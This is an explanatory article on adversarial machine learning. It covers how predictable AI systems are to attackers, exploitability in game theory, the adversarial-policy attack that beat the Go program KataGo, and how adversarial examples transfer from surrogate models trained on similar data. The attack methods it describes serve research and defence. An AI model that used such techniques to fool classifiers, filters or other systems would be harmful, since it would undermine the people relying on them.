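# How adversaries exploit predictable AI systems, and what randomness, secrecy and openness do about it

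## What it means for an adversary to predict an AI system

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Many of the attacks depend on prediction. Someone who can predict how a spam filter or a chatbot will respond can choose what to send it, or prepare for the response. "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system," says Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, in *Big Bad Data*, a Breaking Defense news article on what bad or false data can do to military AI.

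Sadler claims that knowing a system's training data is enough for an adversary to work out its likely blind spots and build inputs that exploit them. Sadler cited no experiment and did not say how often such inputs succeed, what it takes to make them, or what else the attacker has to know. The article itself is more careful and says an adversary who knows the dataset has "at least" a head start. Good data are hard to get, so many developers share the same datasets, which the article gives as a reason to take the danger seriously.

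Two cases in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020) leave open whether an attacker can predict a system from its training data alone. In the first, researchers put a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, and a semiautonomous vehicle's image-recognition software identified it as a speed limit sign. They had both the training data and the algorithm, so the case doesn't show whether the data alone would have been enough. In the second, a team at MIT had neither, yet got an image classifier to label a picture of machine guns as a helicopter. An attacker can evidently succeed without the data. Whether the data alone are enough depends on how much of the rest of the system the attacker can guess.

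### Models, training data and outputs

An AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Programmers set the parameters by running a learning algorithm, which adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training data.

Suppose an email provider builds a toy spam filter from a million messages that its users have marked as spam or legitimate. The filter counts how often each word appears in a message. These counts are its features, the properties of a message that the model takes as input. A learning algorithm uses the marked messages to give each word a weight, such as +3 for "winner", +2 for "free" and −2 for "meeting". The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and sends it to the junk folder if the total is above zero, so the same message always gets the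 same verdict.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes in a text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program running the model turns these scores into probabilities, called the output distribution. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours tokens with high scores. The program divides every score by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has an 88% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 the program always takes the token with the highest score, so repeating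 a question should produce the same answer.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which one large model was asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman. It produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The texts differed because a server processes many users' requests together, so the size of the batch depends on other people's traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers up, which slightly changes the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and version of the chips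 can also change a model's responses.

### Predictability depends on the observer

In the Feynman experiment, the server gives exactly the same outputs whenever it receives exactly the same set of requests, so an operator who sees all the traffic could in principle predict every word. A single user can't see the other requests, so to that user the outputs are effectively random. Predictability therefore depends on the observer as well as the system. It is how accurately a given observer can forecast the system's output from what that observer knows.

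*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes this idea precise by defining unpredictability as the smallest average error that any method in a given family of forecasting methods can reach within a fixed budget of data, computing power and other resources. The paper applies this measure to whether a system will succeed or behave safely, but it also works for the system's exact output. In one example, six imaginary self-driving systems all have an average performance of 62.5%. An observer who knows only how winding the road is can forecast the first system well. Forecasting two others well also requires knowing how foggy it is, and two more are hard to forecast with simple methods even when the observer knows both facts.

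An adversary with a better method can predict a system that was previously unpredictable, even if the system hasn't changed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, describes two researchers who built a detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and then tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025% of the files, and they thought the complicated mathematics inside the detector hid its features from attackers. Biggio, Roli and others then published an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model's score fastest. The two researchers later used this attack to show that detectors of this kind were vulnerable.

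Some uncertainty remains whatever method a forecaster uses. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast gives heads a probability of 0.7 on every toss. The average squared error is then 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and further study can't reduce it. Yet the same forecaster can confidently predict about 700 heads in a thousand tosses. Depending on the attack, an adversary may need to predict the distribution of a system's outputs or one particular output. The distribution is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly or who profits from the average, but an attacker with only one chance has to predict a particular output correctly.

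An attacker's chance of success also depends on how much of the output they have to predict. In the Feynman experiment, guessing "Queens" as the next word would be right more than 99% of the time, but even the most common version of the whole text appeared only 78 times in 1,000.

People are poor judges of how well they can forecast. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) distinguish uncertainty from having seen too little of a system, which more observation reduces, from uncertainty due to real randomness, which remains. They had 200 people forecast the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. More randomness in the program made the forecasts worse, but participants did not rate it as less predictable. Explanations of the program's outputs changed the ratings but not the accuracy of the forecasts. A developer who wants to know how predictable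 a system is to an adversary therefore has to score actual forecasts, because users' impressions can be misleading.

A system can be predictable without performing well. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect, so a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Users want reliability, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides into consistency from run to run, robustness to small changes, limited harm when things go wrong, and predictability. The second paper uses "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well the system's stated confidence matches its record of success.

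Rabanser and colleagues measure an AI agent's consistency on each task by taking the share p of repeated runs that succeed and computing (2p − 1)². An agent that always solves the same 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, the maximum. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04, though its accuracy is the same. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks and found that consistency of outcome was still low in all of them. They prefer failures that recur on the same tasks, since a developer can find those and put guardrails around them. An attacker can find them too, and would then know which request to send, though the study left out deliberate attacks. Whether the attacker gains from this is a question of exploitability, which concerns payoffs rather than accuracy.

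### What the attacker knows

Since predictability depends on the observer's knowledge, a description of an attack has to specify what the attacker knows. Biggio and Roli divide that knowledge into four parts. In the toy spam filter, the training data are the million marked messages, the features are the word counts, the learning algorithm is the procedure that turned messages into weights, and the trained parameters are the weights.

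A white-box attacker knows all four and can therefore calculate how the filter will treat a message. A message containing "free" and "winner" scores +5 and goes to junk, but adding "meeting" three times lowers the score to −1 and sends it to the inbox. Researchers who studied such filters between 2004 and 2006 changed the words with the largest weights first, to make as few changes as possible and keep the message readable. Few real attackers know this much. Developers still test against white-box attackers because the damage done with full knowledge gives an upper limit on the damage done with less. They also follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

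A grey-box attacker typically knows that the filter counts words and what kind of algorithm set the weights, but doesn't have the weights or the messages the provider trained it on. The attacker can collect other spam and ordinary mail, perhaps send some of it through the filter to see how it is sorted, and train a surrogate model, which is the attacker's own filter that behaves like the target. In a harder version, the attacker also has to guess the learning algorithm.

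A black-box attacker of a spam filter can only send messages and see which ones arrive. Some researchers describe this as attacking with no knowledge of the system. Biggio and Roli object that anyone trying to beat a spam filter knows it learned from spam and ordinary mail, and has some idea of which features it uses. Without that idea, the attacker makes no progress. They give the example of a detector that finds malicious software by monitoring programs as they run. Adding code that never runs will not change its result.

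The history of spam suggests that an adversary can evade a system while knowing very little about it. Spammers misspelled the words that filters penalized and added innocent words, which they guessed from a general vocabulary. In 2005 they began to put the whole message inside an image, which required knowing only that filters read text, and not anyone's training data or weights. Email providers then began using software to extract text from images, and spammers covered their images with random noise.

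Sadler's attacker does not fit neatly into this scheme, because they have the data but may lack everything else. The usual grey-box attacker knows the features and the algorithm but lacks the data.

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box | similar data | known | known or guessed | estimated |
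| Black-box | similar data | partly known | guessed | estimated |
| Sadler's | known | not stated | not stated | not stated |

### Watching a system in one setting

An attacker who knows little about a system's insides can still try to predict it by watching what it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) analyzes mathematically how far this can succeed for an AI that picks whichever action its internal model of the world rates best. The paper's assumptions favor the observer, who sees the AI's decisions, the circumstances and the results, and may assume that the AI's model is right about the effect of every decision in the setting where it learned. The paper calls the AI weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision for certain, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

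Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the original setting, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI prefers B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that agree on everything anyone has observed. Under the first, B will help 80% of the new patients and A will help 20%, so an AI with this model chooses B. Under the second, A will help 80% and B will help 40%, so the AI chooses A. Nobody can use records of past behaviour to tell which model an AI has.

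This is because only 40% of the original patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at that level, so the data don't limit how much the two models can disagree about them. Without data, the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A could be anything from −1 to +1. With the observations, it must lie between −0.4 and +0.8. That range still includes zero, so the data don't rule out either treatment.

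An observer predicts an AI better when the new condition was already common in the old setting, or after watching the AI in several settings. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about its surroundings has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule anything out, whatever the past data look like. Prediction also gets harder under weaker assumptions about the AI. If its goal only resembles the one the observer has been measuring, the range of possible preferences widens, and if the two goals have no known connection, the past data are no help in predicting it.

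These limits do constrain an adversary, but less than they seem to. They limit what an observer can prove about the system's behaviour, and an attacker may need only good odds. They also apply only to an observer who has nothing but past behaviour to go on. Someone with a copy of the model can run it in the new setting and see what it does, and someone who can send it queries may be able to stage the new setting and watch the response.

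Adversaries can predict an AI system in three main ways. They can learn what data it was trained on and use that data to build a copy for preparing attacks. They can work out where a developer will collect training data next and plant material there beforehand. Or they can anticipate what a finished system will say or choose, and set up something in advance to exploit it.

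## When a correct forecast becomes an advantage

A correct forecast helps an adversary only if it leads them to a better action than they would have taken without it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can measure how much better. For example, suppose a program plays matching pennies, a children's game, against an opponent. Each side puts down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The opponent wins 1 from the program if the coins match and loses 1 to it if they differ.

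### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy always picks the same action, such as showing heads, while a mixed strategy picks among actions at random with set probabilities. When the program plays strategy x and the opponent plays y, the program's average payoff is u₁(x, y) and the opponent's is u₂(x, y). Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side loses whatever the other wins, so u₂ = −u₁.

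The opponent's best response to x is the strategy that pays them most, given that the program plays x. Fujii (2023), in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values*, writes the payoff it earns as

b₂(x) = max over y of u₂(x, y).

Two strategies x* and y* form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone:

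u₁(x*, y*) ≥ u₁(x, y*) for every x, and u₂(x*, y*) ≥ u₂(x*, y) for every y.

The exploitability of x is how much more a best-responding opponent earns than they would earn at equilibrium:

ε(x) = b₂(x) − u₂(x*, y*).

The formula subtracts the equilibrium payoff because some games favour one side even when both play perfectly. Only an opponent's winnings above that payoff count as exploitation.

### What a biased coin costs

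If the program shows heads with probability p, an opponent who always shows heads wins p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 a round on average, and one who always shows tails wins 1 − 2p. An opponent who knows p chooses the better of the two and wins |2p − 1|. The equilibrium payoff is 0, so this is also the program's exploitability. At p = 0.7, the opponent's forecast is wrong three times in ten, but they still win 0.4 a round on average, or 40 over a hundred rounds.

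An opponent who doesn't know p can estimate it by watching. Suppose they watch 11 rounds and then always bet on the side that came up more often. With p = 0.7, that side will be heads about 92% of the time. The other 8% of the time, they bet on tails and lose an average of 0.4 a round, so their expected gain is 0.4 × (0.92 − 0.08), or about 0.34 a round. Smaller biases are harder to detect and less profitable. At p = 0.55, heads comes up more often in only 63% of such samples, and the same strategy earns an average of less than 0.03 a round.

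At p = 0.5 the opponent can't gain by knowing p, but they could still gain by predicting the individual coins. Computers usually make random choices with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence, so an opponent who learns the seed and the procedure can work out each coin before the program shows it. The program then loses 1 every round, even though its coin is fair. The formula for exploitability doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the opponent knows the probabilities but not the draws.

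### What a player can guarantee when the opponent knows the strategy

The fair coin in matching pennies is an instance of a general result, the minimax theorem, which von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, published in the paper that many regard as the start of game theory. It covers games with two players, a finite number of actions and zero-sum payoffs. For every such game there is a number V, the value of the game, such that

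max over x of min over y of u₁(x, y) = V = min over y of max over x of u₁(x, y),

where x and y range over mixed strategies. On the left, the program announces its probabilities and the opponent replies as well as possible. On the right, the opponent announces first. The program earns V either way, so it loses nothing by letting the opponent know its strategy, provided it has chosen the best one. The guarantee applies to the average over many rounds, and it fails if the opponent can foresee the individual draws.

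The best mix of moves can be less random than an even one. Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, describe a game in which one player hides either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and the other picks a hand and keeps what is in it. Against an opponent who knows the hider's strategy, always using the left hand loses one coin and always using the right loses two. Choosing by a fair coin toss loses one coin on average, because the opponent picks the right hand and finds two coins half the time. The best strategy is to use the left hand two-thirds of the time. This is easier to predict than a fair coin toss but loses only 2/3 of a coin on average. The average is the same whichever hand the opponent picks, so knowing the probabilities doesn't help them choose.

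### Predictable players who lose nothing

In some games, a player loses nothing by announcing a pure strategy. Karlin and Peres give an example with two actions for each side. The program's first action earns it 2 or 3, depending on the opponent's choice, and its second earns 1 or 0. The program should always take the first action. An opponent who knows this will choose the reply that gives the program 2, but they would choose that reply without knowing it too. Karlin and Peres call such a pair of actions a saddle point.

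Go and chess also have pure strategies that nobody can exploit. They are games of perfect information, in which both players see every move, and they involve no chance. In principle, one could work backwards from every possible final position and label each earlier position as a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. A player in a winning position could then always pick the first winning move in alphabetical order, and the opponent could predict the whole game and still lose. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a winning strategy as one that guarantees its user a win. Nobody can compute such a strategy for Go on a full board, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so every real Go program makes mistakes.

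Random play can be very exploitable. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) studied a player that chose every action at random, with equal probabilities, in a tiny version of poker called Leduc poker. No one could predict its next action better than chance, but a best response would still win about 2.4 units a game from it, averaged over the two seats, because the random player ignored its cards and so made bad bets. They also trained an agent for 100,000 games with a standard learning algorithm, and it was slightly more exploitable than the random player.

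Ordinary matches would have hidden much of this weakness. The trained agent lost only 0.72 a game to a program that plays close to equilibrium, less than a third of what it would have lost to a best response. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar gap in a digital card game, where agents that were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each agent was tested this way only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

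Exploitability is a crude measure in games that can only be won or lost. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line. Their method relies on one player's strategy being fixed, which makes that player part of the environment, like the layout of a maze. Only the opponent still has decisions to make, so an ordinary learning algorithm can search for the opponent's best strategy.

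### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023, first posted in 2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues used this approach against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues trained a rival program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. When planning its moves, the rival ran that network to forecast KataGo's replies.

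The rival won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the rival still won 72% of 50 games. Training the rival took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The rival is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The rival can exploit KataGo because KataGo makes a mistake. It could have simulated a perfect player just as easily, but would not have found a mistake to exploit.

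How much accurate prediction helped depended on the attack. In an earlier attack, Wang and colleagues tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the rival was ahead on points. With KataGo at 8 visits, this attack won 88% of games when the rival simulated KataGo exactly, including its search, but only 15% when it used a rough forecast from the network alone. In the ring attack, the rough forecast worked so well that exact simulation added nothing at up to 128 visits, the most they tested. The same rival won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It still forecast their moves as if they were KataGo's, but these programs may also have had somewhat different weaknesses, so bad forecasts may not explain the whole drop.

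A person could carry out the attack without forecasting each move, just by knowing what sort of position KataGo would misjudge. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the rival's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Prediction had helped to find the fault, but afterwards anyone who had read about it could use it.

### Attempts to repair Go programs

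KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original rival won none of 50 games against the new version, even when that version was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the rival further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

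In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against each new rival and then training a rival against the improved KataGo. In the other, they trained a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings.

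| Defended program | Wins by a newly trained attacker | KataGo-style search, visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% | 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI. All the attacks in the table use rings, but Tseng and colleagues also found one that works differently. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

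The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one attacker that started without seeing the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Over those rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them once they were fixed. But each defence covered only the rings in its training games and missed variants that human players find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a Go program that nobody can exploit.

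A mixed design has also shown some promise. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) put transformer layers between convolutional ones and cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. Their test used 24 games from Wang and colleagues' rival, which had trained against a different program. KataGo's defence also looked good against that rival, until a new rival trained against the repaired version.

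### When being predictable pays

A player can gain when an opponent learns their strategy, except in zero-sum games, where the best they can do is lose nothing. The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm gave a small example in 2006. A player called Row chooses Up or Down, and a player called Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff first and then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
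|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, Row plays Up, which gives Row 1 more than Down whatever Column does. Column can work this out, so Column plays Left. This is the only equilibrium, and Row gets 2.

Now suppose Row commits to a strategy, meaning Row fixes it and Column sees it before choosing. If Row commits to Down, Column does best with Right, and Row gets 3. Row has given up the better action to change Column's reply. The commitment has to be binding, because once Column has chosen Right, Row would rather switch to Up and get 4. If Column suspected that Row would switch, Column would go back to Left.

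Row can do better still by committing to a mix. If Row plays Down with probability q, Column earns 1 − q from Left and q from Right, so Column prefers Right when q is above 0.5. Row then gets 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q, so Row wants the smallest q that still leads Column to choose Right. At q = 0.5 Column is indifferent, and Row gets 3.5 if Column breaks the tie in Row's favour. If Row can't count on that tie-break, playing Down 51% of the time earns 3.49. Security agencies use the same idea when they plan patrols that attackers can observe.

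Column learns the probabilities but not the draw, and this matters here as it does in matching pennies. If Column could foresee each draw, Column would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and Row's average would fall from 3.5 to 2.5. That is still more than the 2 Row gets when Column sees nothing.

Whether a player benefits from commitment depends on what they can commit to. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads loses every round. A player who can commit to any mix of moves does at least as well as at equilibrium, provided the opponent breaks ties between best responses in the player's favor. This is because the player can always commit to their equilibrium strategy, and the opponent's equilibrium strategy is already a best response to it.

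### When a forecast does harm

A forecast can hurt the system it describes only if the forecaster's interests are at least partly opposed to the system's. In a two-player game, Column can forecast Row's behaviour correctly, act on the forecast purely out of self-interest, and leave Row better off. For example, a driver who can tell that an automated car will stop at a red light can cross safely, which is what the car's makers want. But someone who wants to trap the car can use the same forecast against it.

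A correct forecast helps the adversary only if it leads to a better response. Forecasting a perfect Go player's moves doesn't, and neither does knowing that a coin is fair, unless the adversary can foresee the tosses. Even when a good response exists, using it can reveal too much about what the adversary knows. Karlin and Peres recall that Polish and British codebreakers in the Second World War could read German messages, but acting on them risked revealing that the code was broken. They also construct a game in which one player learns the result of a coin toss and has to move first. If that player picks the best move for each result, the other can infer the toss from the move, and the informed player earns 1.5 on average, compared with 2.5 for ignoring the toss.

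Finally, the adversary needs the forecast while it can still act on it. An exact simulation of KataGo multiplies the computing power needed for the rival's own search by the number of visits KataGo makes, or about 4,096 times at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues used the rough forecast instead, and it was good enough. A forecast can also become outdated. An attack they had trained on an early version of KataGo did not work well on later ones, because the weaknesses had changed. But the fault with rings lasted through several versions and a deliberate attempt to repair it, which gave attackers time to find it again each time the program changed.

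## What an attacker learns from knowing the training data

Wang, Gleave and colleagues could attack KataGo because they had a copy of it to practise on. Most attackers have no copy of their target, but an attacker who knows what data the target was trained on can try to build a substitute.

An attacker who obtains the training data, or similar data, can train a surrogate model on it and search for inputs that the surrogate gets wrong. Because the attacker controls the surrogate, they can search privately and as often as they like. They then predict that the target model will get the same inputs wrong. If it does, researchers say that the attack transfers.

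In the toy spam filter example, an attacker with their own collection of mail would notice that "meeting" is common in ordinary mail and rare in spam. They could then guess that the provider's filter gives the word a negative weight.

Researchers disagree about how easily attackers can get the data. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) argues that surrogate attacks are the most realistic kind, because training data usually come from public sources, while companies guard their parameters and can limit how often anyone queries a model. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) argues that companies often describe the type of model they use but rarely share their labelled data. It gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to judge patients'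 pain from their faces. Someone trying to obtain drugs could collect pictures of faces and train a surrogate, but probably wouldn't know which categories of pain the hospital's model uses.

### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

Most research on transfer uses image classifiers and adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model get them wrong. A person would still name the changed picture correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains why one such picture often fools several models.

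A feature here is any number computed from an input, such as how furry an animal in a picture looks. Suppose a model sorts pictures into two kinds, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f averages zero over all the pictures. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, which means that f is higher on average for pictures labelled +1 than for those labelled −1. It is also robust if the average of y × f(x) stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Other useful features are fragile, because small changes can make them indicate the wrong label.

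Ordinary training rewards a model only for accuracy, so the model will rely on any useful feature, including fragile ones that people never notice. A second model trained on similar pictures will probably rely on many of the same features. A change that flips these shared features will then fool both models.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each training picture slightly so that an ordinary model put it in a different, randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unchanged test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The new model must have learned mostly from the tiny changes, so those changes contain patterns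 that also occur in real photographs of cats.

In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so what a person could see in a picture always pointed to the wrong class. The new model still got 43.7% right. They then trained five model designs on these pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples.

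If this explanation is right, an attacker needs the same kind of data as the target but not the same examples. Fragile patterns common to cat photographs, for example, will show up in any large collection of them.

Ilyas and colleagues allowed that some adversarial examples might have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how many do. They trained four more copies of a model on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from, and checked whether adversarial examples for the original affected the copies. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 3/255 of the full brightness range, about 40% of the successful examples had almost no effect on the copies. At 8/255, only 0.2% had almost no effect.

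Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiment with adversarial examples that they had designed not to affect the copies. A new model trained on these got 11.3% of ordinary photographs right, which is barely better than guessing. In their repeat of the original experiment, the figure was 62.0%. Ilyas and colleagues' explanation therefore holds up well for mistakes that transfer. Mistakes that don't transfer are quirks of one set of parameters, and an attacker can't foresee them from the data.

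### How much of the damage carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a formula for how much damage a transferred attack does. They measure damage by the target's loss ℓ, which grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. The gradient of the loss, ∇ℓ, points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length ‖∇ℓ‖ is the rate of that rise. Adding a small change δ to the input raises the loss by about δ · ∇ℓ.

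An attacker without the target's parameters can't compute ∇ℓ, so they follow the surrogate's gradient, ∇ℓ̂, instead. A change of size ε in that direction is δ = ε∇ℓ̂/‖∇ℓ̂‖. Substituting this into δ · ∇ℓ gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is negative, the attack makes the target's answer better.

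Suppose ε is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4 and the cosine is 0.3. The attack raises the target's loss by about 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Whether that is enough to cause a mistake depends on how close the model was to making one. An attacker with full knowledge would follow the target's own gradient, so the cosine would be 1 and the loss would rise by about 2.0. To match that with the surrogate, an attacker would need a change of about 1.7, which people might notice. The formula is also less reliable for large changes, unless the model responds to its input almost linearly.

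A cosine of 0.3 is much better than chance. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost at right angles, with a typical cosine of about ±0.02. A random change of the same size would typically move the loss by about 0.04, and be as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Knowing the training data helps the attacker only by improving the cosine between their change and the target model's gradient. The size of the change depends on how much they can alter without anyone noticing, and the length of the gradient depends on the target. Developers can shorten the gradient by penalizing large parameters during training, which makes the model respond more smoothly and limits the damage that even an attacker with full knowledge can do.

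Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on several kinds of models, including ones that sort handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the targets. Attacks transferred better when the gradients were better aligned, as the formula predicts. Simpler surrogates also tended to work better. A complicated model's loss can change a lot when its training sample changes, so an attack may exploit a bump in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't have.

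### Does sharing more data help?

Richards and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains an extra advantage from having the exact examples the target was trained on. They trained pairs of models with the same design, a target and a surrogate, each on half of a dataset. Within the classes that both models learned, the two training sets shared anywhere from none to all of their examples, while their total size stayed the same. They also varied how many classes the two models shared, since a real attacker may not know the target's categories. They ran each combination five times and measured how much the attack lowered the target's accuracy.

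| Dataset | Number of classes | Correlation between success and shared data | Correlation between success and shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A correlation of 1 means that success rises in a straight line with sharing, and a negative correlation means that success tends to fall as sharing rises. Success tended to rise with the amount of shared data on three of the datasets, but it tended to fall on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this. The number of pictures per class may matter, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have 5,000 or more training pictures in each class, so any half of them will show much the same patterns. CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet have about 500 or 600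 per class, so a model may depend more on which ones it learned from.

The results are consistent with Ilyas and colleagues. Even a surrogate that shared no examples with the target was trained on other examples from the same dataset, so its data were of the same kind. The experiment measures how much an attacker gains from having the target's exact training pictures, which seems to vary by dataset.

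Results on the two larger datasets also varied more from run to run when the models had few classes in common, which is a serious problem for an attacker with only one chance. Richards and colleagues then modified the attack so that it didn't depend on any particular class in the surrogate. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, success then hardly changed with the number of shared classes and rose steadily with shared data. Some of the confusing pattern therefore came from the original attack, but they didn't report the same test for CIFAR-10. They also allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is nearly a third of the brightness range, and some of the attack's success may have come from degrading the image.

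### Knowing everything except the parameters

Two models trained on identical data can still differ. Training usually starts from random parameters, and where the data are sparse, these starting values can determine where the model draws the boundary between two classes. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, imagined an attacker who knows the target's training data, design and learning algorithm but not its parameters. They trained one surrogate and 100 targets that differed only in their random starting values, and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits.

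On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets. With 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and a larger network, the average was 36%. The target made the same mistake as the surrogate just 2% of the time on digits and 23% on photographs. Most of the attacks failed even though the attacker had the training data and a good deal more, which counts against Sadler's claim that knowing a system's data is enough to fool it.

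Testing attacks on the surrogate was also a poor way to predict which ones would succeed. Katzir and Elovici trained a second surrogate on CIFAR-10 in the same way and ran matching attacks on both. After they excluded examples that fooled no target, the two surrogates gave the same result only 27% of the time.

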